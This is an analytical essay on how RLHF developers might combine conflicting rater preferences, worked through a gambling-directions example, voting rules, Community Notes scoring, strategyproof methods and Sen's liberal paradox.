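### Instructing raters

Suppose the developer tells raters to choose the answer they would want if they had asked the question themselves. The 60 raters who never gamble may not know what to do. If they all skip the pair, the directions win by 30 labels to 10. If they choose at random, the directions win by about 60 to 40. But if the objectors imagine themselves as gamblers who ought to be stopped, they will still choose the refusal.

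The developer could also leave the question unchanged and correct the raters' beliefs. Some objectors may think that most gamblers end up in debt. If the developer gave them accurate figures and six of the 45 changed their minds, the directions would win by 51 to 49. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) similarly recommends showing raters examples of the AI system's behavior before they label, to correct their beliefs about it. Since such examples can shift preferences, the paper distinguishes calibration from manipulation by whether the examples are representative. By that test, a developer who showed raters only people enjoying an occasional bet would be manipulating them.

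Accurate information can change a nosy preference only if the preference depends on a mistake. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong even when nobody loses much will still choose the refusal.

### Filtering out labels

A developer that could recognize every objector could delete their 45 labels, and the directions would then win by 45 to 10. A real filter would make mistakes. Suppose it catches a share c of the objectors' labels and wrongly removes 10% of everyone else's. On average, this leaves

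directions: 0.9 × 45 = 40.5

refusal: 0.9 × 10 + 45(1 − c) = 54 − 45c

The directions win when 40.5 is greater than 54 − 45c, which happens when c is above 0.3. The filter can therefore miss almost 70% of the objectors and still reverse the result.

A filter this weak is enough because the refusal leads by only ten labels, and objectors supply 45 of its 55. Removing their labels at a somewhat higher rate than other people's soon eliminates the lead.

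This is also a danger, because a reversal doesn't show that the filter can recognize objectors. Deleting 11 of the 55 refusal labels at random would also reverse the result, by 45 to 44. If the raters had been 45 own-users and 55 quitters, the same deletion would have overridden the quitters, who wanted help with their own gambling. A slightly biased filter can decide the outcome of any close question without anyone noticing.

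Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, show what it takes to filter labels by a hidden trait, in their case how attentive a user is. Each user compares answers from two language models, one stronger than the other. The method assumes that the user picks the stronger model's answer with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick it, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone tossing a coin to 1. An algorithm estimates η for each user from their past choices, and the developer keeps only the attentive users' labels.

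The choices alone aren't enough to determine both μ and η. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ at 0.6, or mostly careless with μ at 1 and η at 0.2. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating μ separately from a few dozen comparisons that experts have labelled.

A filter for nosy preferences would need a similar benchmark, and it is hard to think of a good one. The developer could use the choices of people with a personal stake, 75% of whom want directions. But a rater who chose differently might be a quitter.

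### Filtering out spite

A narrower filter would remove only hostile preferences, as Harsanyi proposed on moral grounds. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, give a different reason to remove them. They wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict and large-scale suffering involving AI. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This includes vengefulness and hostility towards particular groups.

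Macé and colleagues are mainly concerned about conflict between powerful AI systems. Both sides usually lose something in a fight, which gives them a reason to settle. A spiteful system would have less reason to settle, because it would count the other side's losses partly as a gain. It might also harm others simply because it valued doing so. The researchers focus on preferences because agents tend to preserve the ones they have. Preventing spite early might therefore help even if developers otherwise failed to give a system the goals they intended.

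A system could learn spite from people, for instance from someone who often retaliates when it does them no good. Macé and colleagues suggest filtering out human feedback that could select for spite and instructing the people who give demonstrations. They also note that an unconditional wish to do others serious harm is rare in people, while a wish to punish perceived wrongdoers is found everywhere, which suggests looking for spite in how people respond to perceived wrongdoing.

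Spite is hard to filter out because some punishment is justified. Suppose a user's business partner has stolen from her, and a rater prefers the answer that advises her to sue. The rater may want the partner to suffer, or may want the user to recover her money and the lawsuit to deter other partners from stealing. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behaviour, and say that researchers still need a clearer idea of what counts as strong evidence of spite. People's own explanations may not reveal their motives. The post cites evidence that people name deterrence when asked to justify revenge, but set punishments mainly to match the offence.

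Removing spite could also backfire, because rivals might offer worse deals to a well-intentioned system if they thought it less likely to retaliate. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small and think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm. Their post is a research proposal and reports no experiments.

Even a filter that removed every spiteful label would leave most objectors' labels in place, because most objectors aren't spiteful. A man who wants nobody to gamble would be content if everyone lost the urge, while a spiteful man would be disappointed because he wants to stop people from doing what they enjoy.

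### Giving labels less weight

Instead of deleting the objectors' labels, the developer could multiply their part of the training penalty by a number k between 0 and 1. With d as the directions' score minus the refusal's, the total penalty becomes

−45 log σ(d) − (10 + 45k) log σ(−d)

and the best fit is d = ln(45 / (10 + 45k)). The directions score higher when 10 + 45k is less than 45, so when k is below 35/45, or about 0.78.

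The last column of the table assumes that the system initially gave each answer half the time, and that the next stage of training multiplied its odds of giving the directions by e^(10d).

| Weight on objectors' labels (k) | Total weight for refusal | Directions' score minus refusal's | How often the system gives directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 50.5 | −0.12 | 24% |
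| 0.7 | 41.5 | +0.08 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 32.5 | +0.33 | 96% |
| 0 | 10 | +1.50 | Over 99.9% |

Most of the change in the system's behaviour happens between weights of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who thinks objectors should count for "a bit less" could mean either number, and moral arguments for giving them less weight don't include a specific number.

This calculation also gives the deferrers full weight, although their preference is just as much about other people. If the developer discounts both groups equally, the directions have a weight of 30 + 15k and the refusal has a weight of 10 + 45k, so the directions outweigh the refusal only if k is below two thirds.

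The developer wouldn't have to identify individual objectors if it knew how common they were, which it could learn from a separate survey of the raters. With k at 0.5, giving every refusal label a weight of 32.5/55, or about 0.59, produces the same score. But this would also reduce the quitters' weight by 41%, and the discount would be wrong if the developer surveyed the wrong people.

### Collecting separate judgments

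Coyne recommends splitting the raters' task into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and method of combining results. Coyne thinks "helpful", "honest" and "harmless" each cover several questions, and that the raters' proper role depends on which one they are answering. Raters should supply evidence on whether a dose of medicine is correct, since that is a matter of fact. Whether a song lyric is offensive depends on what a community thinks, so the developer needs a representative sample. A company can mostly choose its assistant's tone itself, but Coyne would give representative raters authority over how the assistant handles political controversies.

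For gambling, the developer could train one reward model on the labels of the 40 raters with a personal stake and another on the labels of the 60 without one. The directions lead by 1.10 on the first and trail by 1.10 on the second. If the second score has a weight of w relative to the first, the combined difference is

1.10 − 1.10w

and the directions win when w is below 1. At equal weights the answers tie, even though more people contributed to the second score.

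The value of w is a moral choice, but outsiders could see it and object to it, and the developer could change it without collecting new labels. Coyne admits that the proposal doesn't determine how much each judgment should count, but replies that any single reward already contains such weights implicitly. The proposal would also take more computing power than a single pipeline.

Adding up separate scores works only if a rater's preference about one quality doesn't depend on the others. *Aggregation* calls such preferences separable and warns that raters' preferences often aren't separable, since a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm. For example, raters may value clarity in directions to a library and dislike it in instructions for making a bomb. A separate score for clarity would reward the clearest bomb instructions, and the developer would need a large enough safety penalty,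 or a veto, to cancel that reward.

### Correcting for shared viewpoints

The social network X uses a method that doesn't require anyone to state a motive. In its Community Notes programme, users write short notes that correct misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. A simple vote would favour notes that suit the largest political group. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the alternative that the company, then called Twitter, developed. It predicts each rating, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, as

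rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note seems beyond what leniency and viewpoint explain. The last term multiplies the rater's position on a viewpoint scale, f_u, by the note's position, f_n. This product raises the predicted rating when the two positions are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The model estimates these positions from patterns of agreement among raters, without data on anyone's politics.

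The platform judges a note by i_n alone. Wojcik and colleagues set the threshold for showing a note publicly at 0.40, and *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the same figure.

To see what this removes in a simplified case, suppose 80 raters have a position of +1 and 20 have a position of −1, all raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.5.

| Note | Helpful, +1 side | Helpful, −1 side | Simple average | f_n | i_n |
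|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fairly useful | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Very useful | 95% | 91% | 94% | 0.02 | 0.43 |

The partisan note has a higher average rating than the fairly useful one because most raters share its viewpoint. The model attributes those high ratings to viewpoint, so the partisan note's term is zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) explains the note term as the average rating left after subtracting leniency and viewpoint, with every rater counted equally. The real model also penalizes large values, five times as heavily for the note term as for the viewpoint positions. It therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before raising the note term.

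The method did well in Twitter's own tests. In a December 2021 survey, people who saw a note chosen by the method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. The reduction was 22% for notes chosen by an older rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful. The researchers used that survey to select the method, so the 41% figure may be too high. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction for the method's notes was 26%. When Twitter randomly showed or hid notes during normal use, people who saw them were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. These results concern notes about facts, and nobody has shown that the same correction would work as well for preferences about how an AI system should behave.

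Applied to gambling, the correction would remove the own-users' wish for directions along with the objectors' disapproval. Suppose that each rater has judged answers to many prompts, and that the model's scale separates permissive raters from restrictive ones. The permissive raters like the directions and the restrictive raters like the refusal, so both answers get a note term of zero. A third answer that both sides found acceptable would score higher than both the directions and the refusal.

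If the scale instead runs from political left to right, and 55% of raters on each side prefer the refusal, viewpoint explains none of the disagreement. The refusal gets a note term of +0.05 and the directions get −0.05, so the majority wins, just as it would without the correction.

Andreou and Sirivianos (2026, *Two Fault Lines*) found that the single scale in X's model is not enough. They fitted the basic model to 212.9 million public ratings and added a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. The second scale improved predictions of ratings not used to fit the model by about a quarter as much as the first had, and a third added almost nothing.

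They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters on the first scale, which they interpret as left versus right. X had published 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. The divisive notes had low note terms whether the researchers fitted one scale or two, so the missing scale didn't cause the gap, and some of the notes may really have been less helpful. But a model with one scale records only that they were less helpful, not that raters at one end of the second scale supported them.

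Adding more scales does not remove a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a user asks how to join a small religious group that both left-wing and right-wing raters distrust, and 90% of each side prefer an answer that urges the user to stay away. With μ at 0.5, that answer gets a note term of 0.40, which is above X's threshold. The model therefore scores the shared prejudice as quality. It would score a shared wish to protect fraud victims the same way, and cannot distinguish the two.

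### Raters who know the rule

According to An and Du, raters act strategically once they understand how a developer combines their labels. Such raters could exploit every method discussed so far. If the objectors' labels have a weight of 0.5, an objector can double his influence by saying that he is trying to quit gambling. If 26 of the 45 objectors did so, the total weight for the refusal would rise from 32.5 to 45.5, and the refusal would beat the directions. Checking such claims would mean investigating the raters' private lives.

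Raters can also lie about the answers themselves. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a method strategyproof if a rater can never do better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. They proved that two existing methods for learning from diverse raters lack this property. For one of them, a single strategic rater can in the worst case make the resulting system almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, he overstates his preference about a feature that no rater cares about, which gives him influence over everything else.

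Kleine Buening and colleagues show that any strategyproof method with n raters can end up with only 1/n of the best achievable average utility. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and either can be terrible for most people.

As a partial remedy, they propose fitting a separate reward to each rater and taking the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters give a feature weights of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. If the last rater claims a weight of 100 instead, the average jumps from 1.8 to 21.2, but the median stays at 2. The full method also allows for uncertainty in each rater's estimated weights. It is approximately strategyproof, but only if rewards are linear, each rater has labelled a sufficiently varied set of answers, and the system can vary each feature independently of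 the others.

Strategic raters are less of a threat when they can change only which answer they choose, not how consistently they choose it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, RLHF then approaches a strategyproof rule that settles each issue by a separate vote. The original gambling example fits this result because, with two answers and equal weights, an objector can't do better than to choose the refusal, which he honestly prefers. He gains a reason to lie when the developer gives different motives different weights.

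Community Notes has a partial defence against bad raters. After a first round of scoring, the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional results less than 66% of the time. Together with a check on the notes people had written, this removed about half of all raters. These filters may stop careless or malicious people, but they also exclude people who sincerely disagree with the provisional results. Andreou and Sirivianos cite simulations in which small coordinated groups could still manipulate which notes appeared.

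### Protection for third parties

Raters are rarely the people an answer would harm, so their labels about harmlessness mostly reflect preferences about other people. Suppose a user asks for an email that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details. Of 100 raters, three choose the email because they would use it themselves, and 97 choose a refusal for the victims' sake. If the developer removed every label based on preferences about other people, only the three labels in favor of the email would remain.

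Giving those labels less weight does much less damage than removing them. The refusal wins if each of the 97 labels has a weight above 3/97, or about 0.03. If labels from objectors and from victims' defenders all had a weight of 0.5, the system would give gambling directions and refuse to write the email.

The same weight fails when more people would gain from harming someone. Suppose a landlord asks for a pretext to keep a departing tenant's deposit. Of 100 raters, 45 are landlords who would use the pretext, and 55 choose a refusal out of concern for tenants. If their concern gets a weight of 0.5, the pretext wins by 45 to 27.5. A developer who wanted a refusal here and directions in the gambling case would have to give the two kinds of concern different weights.

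The developer could give full weight to concern for people the user might harm, and less to concern about what users do with their own lives. This is close to how many liberals think about law, but it doesn't settle the gambling case. Someone who objects to gambling can point out that a gambler's children also suffer when the rent money is gone. The developer would have to decide whether to treat that person's preference as protecting third parties or as an excuse for controlling gamblers.

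Coyne warns against what other philosophers call "agency laundering", in which a company attributes a decision to its raters while keeping control of it. A company that set the objectors' weight at 0.5 could not honestly say that its 100 raters had chosen to give gambling directions. Most of them chose the refusal, and the directions won because of the weight the company picked.

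## Would personal models or a different voting rule do better?

A developer could combine all the labels with a different voting rule instead of discounting some of them. It could also train a separate reward model for each user, so that raters no longer compete over a single answer.

### Three answers and three rules

With only two answers, most voting rules follow the majority, so comparing them takes a third. Let answer C now be directions to a legal venue plus information on help for people who gamble too much. Suppose that the 100 raters rank the answers like this:

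| Group | Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-users | 30 | A (directions) | C | B |
| Quitters | 10 | B (refusal) | C | A |
| Objectors | 45 | B (refusal) | C | A |
| Deferrers | 15 | C (directions plus help) | A | B |

Under Borda count, each rater gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. A gets 75 points, B gets 110 and C gets 115, so C wins. Only 15 raters rank C first, but the other 85 rank it second. A standard reward model ranks answers in the same order as Borda count when it can score each answer independently. Here it would score C about 0.07 above B, and A about 0.48 below B. It would predict that 52% of raters choose C over B, although only 45% do.

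Voting rules that follow pairwise majorities pick B, because B beats both A and C by 55 to 45. An answer that beats every other answer head to head is called a Condorcet winner.

Another rule scores each answer by the worst rank any group gives it. Some group ranks A last and some group ranks B last, but no group ranks C below second, so C wins.

Without the objectors, 45 of the remaining 55 raters prefer A to B and 30 prefer A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner. A also wins the Borda count, with 75 points to 70 for C and 20 for B.

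| Rule | All 100 raters | Without the objectors |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | C | A |
| Majority comparison | B | A |
| Worst-off group, by ranks | C | C |

The choice of rule and the choice of whose preferences count are therefore separate decisions. With all 100 raters, none of these rules picks the plain directions, although 30 of the 40 people with a personal stake rank them first. A developer who thinks the objectors shouldn't count can't rely on a new voting rule to leave them out. Excluding them also doesn't settle which rule to use, since the worst-off rule still picks C because of the quitters.

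In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should make both decisions deliberately, using social choice theory. They expect the resulting system to be fairer, because it would take more people's views into account, and more accurate on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They also expect more people to accept it.

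The argument from accuracy supports asking a varied group whether gambling directions lead people into debt, but not counting a wish that nobody should gamble, since that wish isn't a claim about facts. Giving objectors a vote could raise or lower acceptance of the system, because they might trust it more while gamblers might trust it less.

Conitzer and colleagues don't claim that the theory identifies one best rule. They give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three voting rules (Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs) each produce a different winner. Two companies could therefore hire raters with identical views and still build assistants that answer differently if they used different voting rules. For this reason, Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, proposes that developers publish the voting rule they use so that auditors can compare systems.

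### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea of protecting the worst-off group into a training method. It fits a separate reward model for each group of raters. The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance, because the expectation-maximization algorithm alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and refitting each group's reward model. The method then trains one language model to maximize the reward for the group it serves worst.

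They also proved a limit on how well a single reward can serve a group. Let s be the group's share of the population, and let ε measure how distinctive its preferences are. Other things being equal, the group's loss compared with a system trained for it alone is at least proportional to

ε(1 − s)

so small groups with unusual preferences have the largest guaranteed losses. For ε to be positive, the group must differ from some other group by more than all the remaining groups do. If raters compare only A and B, the own-users don't meet this condition, because deferrers differ from objectors just as much as they do. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the own-users' loss, even though the refusal wins.

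In an experiment with film reviews, a majority group wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. Training with a single reward produced very positive text without regard to length. The minority lost out even though a short, positive review would have satisfied both groups. Questions like the gambling one are harder because no answer is everyone's favourite.

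The method would also have trouble with the gambling raters. Quitters and objectors rank the three answers identically, so their labels would put them in the same group. The developer would then protect that group without knowing whether its members would ever receive the answer. This would be a problem even if the group were small, because the method gives a group of five as much weight as a group of 45.

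A further problem is that Bradley-Terry scores don't have a common zero. Suppose that the system must settle on one answer, and that two groups have these scores:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-users | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Objectors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Objectors, with 5 added to every score | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

With the original scores, the lowest score is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, so C wins. Adding 5 to all the objectors' scores doesn't change their predicted choices, which depend only on differences between scores. But the lowest scores are now 3 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, so A wins.

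Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this point. Many sets of rewards can fit the same choices. Under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards, such as the average, give the same ranking for all of those sets. They conclude that a single system for everyone should maximize the average. A defender of the worst-off rule could set each group's least favourite answer to zero, but this assumes that groups are equally badly off when they get their least favourite answers, a moral assumption that no label can confirm.

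Both approaches need more information than pooled labels contain. Anonymous labels don't reveal the average or distinguish indifferent raters from strongly divided ones, whom an egalitarian rule might treat very differently. Halpern and colleagues report that under some conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify the types of rater and how common each type is.

### Training towards the majority's choice

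In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) train a preference model instead of one that scores each answer separately. The preference model takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. It doesn't have to place the answers on a single scale, so it can represent that B beats C by 55 to 45 while C beats A by 70 to 30.

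The language model then plays a game. It writes one answer, and an opponent writes another. In one version, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the model before this stage of training. The preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first answer, and training raises that chance. The goal is the Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative can beat more than half the time:

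maximize over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where π and π′ are policies, or rules for how often to give each answer.

The equilibrium may require the system to vary its answers. Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers, here called X, Y and Z. In a population close to theirs, 30% of people always prefer Y to X, 35% always prefer X to Z, and 35% always prefer Z to Y. Each group splits evenly on the other pairs. A majority therefore prefers Y to X, X to Z, and Z to Y, so every answer loses to one of the others.

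A standard reward model scores X slightly higher than Y or Z, and strong training on that reward would make the system always answer X. At the Nash equilibrium, the system answers X 35% of the time, Y 35%, and Z 30%. If the 30% group grew to 36% and the other two shrank to 32% each, the reward-trained system would switch entirely to Y, while the equilibrium would change by only a few percentage points.

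Randomizing helps minorities only when majority preferences form a cycle, and in the gambling example they don't. A majority prefers B to each alternative, so the equilibrium is to refuse every time, whether that majority is 55% or 95%. Nash learning would therefore give the objectors more of what they want than Borda count, which picks C.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, prove that Nash learning approximates a much older voting rule called a maximal lottery. This rule assigns probabilities to the options so that no other set of probabilities would beat them in a majority vote on average. They also show that raters with no view don't distort the result if they choose at random. This would help if some of the 60 raters who never gamble didn't care which answer won.

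They tested the idea by training copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to name a favourite colour. In one imaginary population, 40% of people rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other 60% rank blue first, then red, then green. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated comparisons.

| Population | Standard RLHF | Method based on maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Blue has a 3 to 2 majority, green included | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
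| Same preferences, green removed | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Majorities go round in a circle | One arbitrary colour | Each about a third of the time |

With green included, red wins on Borda count because all five people prefer red to green. The same effect lifted polite directions above the refusal in the earlier example, once curt directions were included. In that example, a maximal lottery would have picked the refusal no matter how often raters saw the curt directions. The experiment is a clean test of the theory, but it uses three colour words and invented raters, which makes it very different from open-ended conversations. Halpern and colleagues also note that near-duplicates of an answer can still affect a maximal lottery, although exact duplicates can't.

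Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee on average utility than standard reward modelling. Halpern and colleagues report this result by Gölz and co-authors, which makes the same assumptions as their result on Borda count. When η, the sharpness of raters' choices, is large, the best answer's average utility is at most about η/2 times a maximal lottery's. No rule that gets one anonymous comparison from each rater can guarantee a better ratio.

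The guarantee still allows large losses, and the utility it refers to includes raters' feelings about other people's lives. In the earlier example with made-up strengths of feeling, the directions scored 50 points more in total than the refusal, but a model trained by Nash learning on those raters' consistent choices would always refuse.

### Loss functions for other voting rules

A developer can also keep the usual single score and change the training penalty, or loss, that determines it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents smooth losses designed to imitate two voting rules that always pick the Condorcet winner if there is one. Copeland's rule ranks answers by their head-to-head wins minus losses. Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons.

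For the gambling raters, B wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, so Copeland's rule ranks them B, C, A. Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking, because it contradicts 120 of the 300 comparisons, fewer than any other ranking. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with either rule would change the winner from C to B.

The Copeland loss gives little extra credit for widening an already large gap between scores. It also includes a small penalty on large gaps, because otherwise the best gap would be infinite. An and colleagues prove that for any single pair of answers, the loss is lowest when the majority's choice has the higher score. They also prove that in a limiting case, a quantity computed from the final scores equals a Copeland count.

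The second proof counts the wins that the scores imply, not the majorities among raters, so it doesn't show that fitting one set of scores to many pairs will reproduce Copeland's ranking. In its sharpest form, the loss applies the same penalty to every comparison that the scores contradict, which makes it closer to Kemeny's rule. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules agree in the gambling example, but they can disagree when majorities form a cycle. The experiments used synthetic data.

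Some developers may already be using something close to Copeland's rule without having chosen it. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace several raters' choices with the majority's choice before training. If all 100 raters judged every pair, the training data would then record only that B beats A, B beats C and C beats A. A reward model fitted to those labels would rank B first, while one fitted to the original percentages would rank C first.

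Other researchers start from a property they want the result to have. Hollender and Kraiczy, for example, looked for ways to make training respect unanimous preferences. That requirement wouldn't rule anything out in the gambling example, because the raters disagree about every pair.

Hollender and Kraiczy think the unanimity requirement matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. Suppose a principle of helpfulness ranks the answers C, A, B, because C contains the most information, and a principle of harmlessness ranks them B, C, A. Both rank C above A, so a method that respects unanimity couldn't pick A. The objectors' opinion would then affect the result only through whoever wrote the principles and decided what counts as harm.

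### A reward model for each person

All these rules choose one policy for everyone. Personal reward models let the system answer own-users and quitters differently. Training a full model for each person would require far more labels than most people will ever give, so Halpern and colleagues describe methods that learn a few shared scores and then estimate how much each person cares about each of them:

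personal score = w₁ × shared score 1 + w₂ × shared score 2 + …

For example, one shared score might measure access to gambling, with A at 1, B at 0 and C at 0.8. The other might measure protection from gambling, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5.

| Person | Weight on access | Weight on protection | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-user | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Quitter or objector | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.66 |
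| Deferrer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 |

These two weights reproduce every ranking in the example. When an own-user asks where to gamble, the system gives directions, and when a quitter asks, it refuses. All 40 people with a stake get their first choice. Always giving directions would satisfy 30 of them, and always refusing would satisfy ten. If the system answered at random in proportion to the original labels, giving directions 45% of the time, it would satisfy about 19 of the 40 on average. Worse, it would sometimes give directions to people trying to quit.

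Personal models can't meet the objectors' preference, because a strict setting on an objector's own account doesn't affect what anyone else gets. They do give deferrers what they want, which is for other adults to decide for themselves. A developer who adopts personal models for gambling has therefore sided with the deferrers on how the system should treat other people.

There may be good reasons to accept that view, including Dworkin's and Harsanyi's reasons for disregarding preferences about other people's lives. But the developer can't present the result as a compromise that respects everybody's preferences.

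In the table, a quitter and an objector have the same weights because they choose the same answers. If the system learns from objectors that people with those weights also want refusals about alcohol and horoscopes, it may start refusing a quitter's harmless questions about both. More labels from the quitter would correct the mistake, but these methods are attractive mainly because they need only a few labels from each person. Halpern and colleagues mention a different worry, that personalization may narrow the range of information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

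Personal models don't protect third parties. A fraudster's own reward model would give a high score to an email that tricks pensioners, and the pensioners' reward models would not affect the answer. Shirali and colleagues accept that a single policy can be preferable where safety matters more than individual taste. A developer could set the same limits for all users and personalize answers within them. It would then need to decide whether those limits allow gambling, and people who object to gambling would again be competing with people who want to gamble themselves over one rule for everyone.

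### Sen's liberal paradox

Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that letting people decide their own affairs can conflict with giving everybody what they unanimously prefer. As Mishra states it, the theorem concerns three conditions on a rule that chooses among options:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for any preferences that people may have.
- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers x to y, the rule doesn't choose y.
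- **Minimal liberalism:** at least two people each have a protected pair of options. If such a person prefers x to y within their own pair, the rule doesn't choose y.

No rule satisfies all three requirements. To prove this, we need only one set of preferences for which the requirements together rule out every option, and Prude and Lewd's preferences are an example. There is one copy of the controversial book, and Prude has the same preferences as before. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy the thought of Prude reading it even more.

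| Option | Prude's rank | Lewd's rank | Why the rule can't choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1 | 3 | Whether Lewd or nobody reads it is Lewd's decision, and he wants to read it |
| Prude reads it | 2 | 1 | Whether Prude or nobody reads it is Prude's decision, and he doesn't want to |
| Lewd reads it | 3 | 2 | Both would rather Prude read it |

Every option is ruled out, so no rule can satisfy the conditions with these protected pairs. The ranking forms a cycle in which Lewd reading beats nobody reading, nobody reading beats Prude reading, and Prude reading beats Lewd reading. Similar examples cover the other ways of assigning the protected pairs.

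The circle depends on nosy preferences. If each man cared only about his own reading, Prude would want to avoid reading the book and Lewd would want to read it. Both would then prefer Lewd reading it to Prude reading it, so the rule could choose that option without breaking any condition. The unanimous preference in the circle exists only because Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd and Lewd wants to see Prude read it.

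Mishra applies the theorem to AI outputs. In his example, two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (output 1), that it isn't (output 2), and that its agenda is too complicated for either label (output 3). Rater A opposes the party but would rather stay neutral than reveal a bias, and ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2. Rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences puts output 3 above output 1 and output 2 above output 3, and that this leads to an inconsistency.

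The theorem is sound, but this example doesn't illustrate it, because these rankings don't create a circle. The only preference the raters share is for output 3 over output 1, so the rule can choose output 2 without violating Pareto or either of the rights that Mishra describes. To create a circle, rater B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3, with A deciding between outputs 1 and 3 and B deciding between 2 and 3. But B is supposed to be defending the party, and would be unlikely to rank the output that calls it fascist first.

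It is also unclear why either rater should have a protected choice here. Sen's example was the colour of a person's walls, which others can leave to that person, but a statement that an assistant makes to every user is not private to any rater. Mishra concludes from the theorem that no system built democratically through RLHF can respect everyone's private preferences, and recommends aligning systems with particular groups or tasks. When a system must give everybody the same answer, the theorem is not needed to show that it cannot satisfy everyone, because own-users and quitters want different answers to the same question.

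### When each user gets a separate answer

Sen's idea of a private choice fits AI systems better when an assistant can give different users different answers, but separate answers don't always remove the paradox. Suppose Prude and Lewd each have an account with an assistant that can supply or withhold the book, and each has a right to decide what his own account does.

| Who gets the book | Prude's rank | Lewd's rank | Why the rule can't choose it |
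|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 | Lewd would choose to get it |
| Only Prude | 2 | 2 | Prude would choose not to get it |
| Only Lewd | 3 | 3 | Both would rather only Prude got it |
| Both | 4 | 1 | Prude would choose not to get it |

If each man sets his own account as he likes, only Lewd gets the book, though both would prefer that only Prude got it. This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that suits them and end up with a result they both like less than another possible one.

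The gambling example avoids this problem. If own-users get directions and quitters get refusals, changing any user's answer makes that user worse off, so no alternative is better for everyone. The objectors don't get what they want, but the rule doesn't produce a contradiction. With separate answers, the paradox arises when at least two users would each give up their own preferred answer to change the other's.

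Ordinary labels can't show how often that happens, because raters never choose between arrangements such as "the book for me but not for him" and "the book for him but not for me".

A standard solution is to weaken the Pareto condition so that a unanimous preference doesn't count when it rests on preferences about matters that are other people's own business. The rule can then let only Lewd have the book, but everyone involved prefers another available outcome. To apply the weaker condition, a developer would also have to know why people agree, which their labels don't record.

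The exception would do more harm if it were drawn too broadly. If all 100 raters want the assistant to withhold a former partner's new address from a user, their preference is about what someone else may have. Ignoring it would expose the partner. The developer could avoid this by treating the address as the partner's business rather than the user's, but it would then have to decide whose business the answer is for every kind of request.
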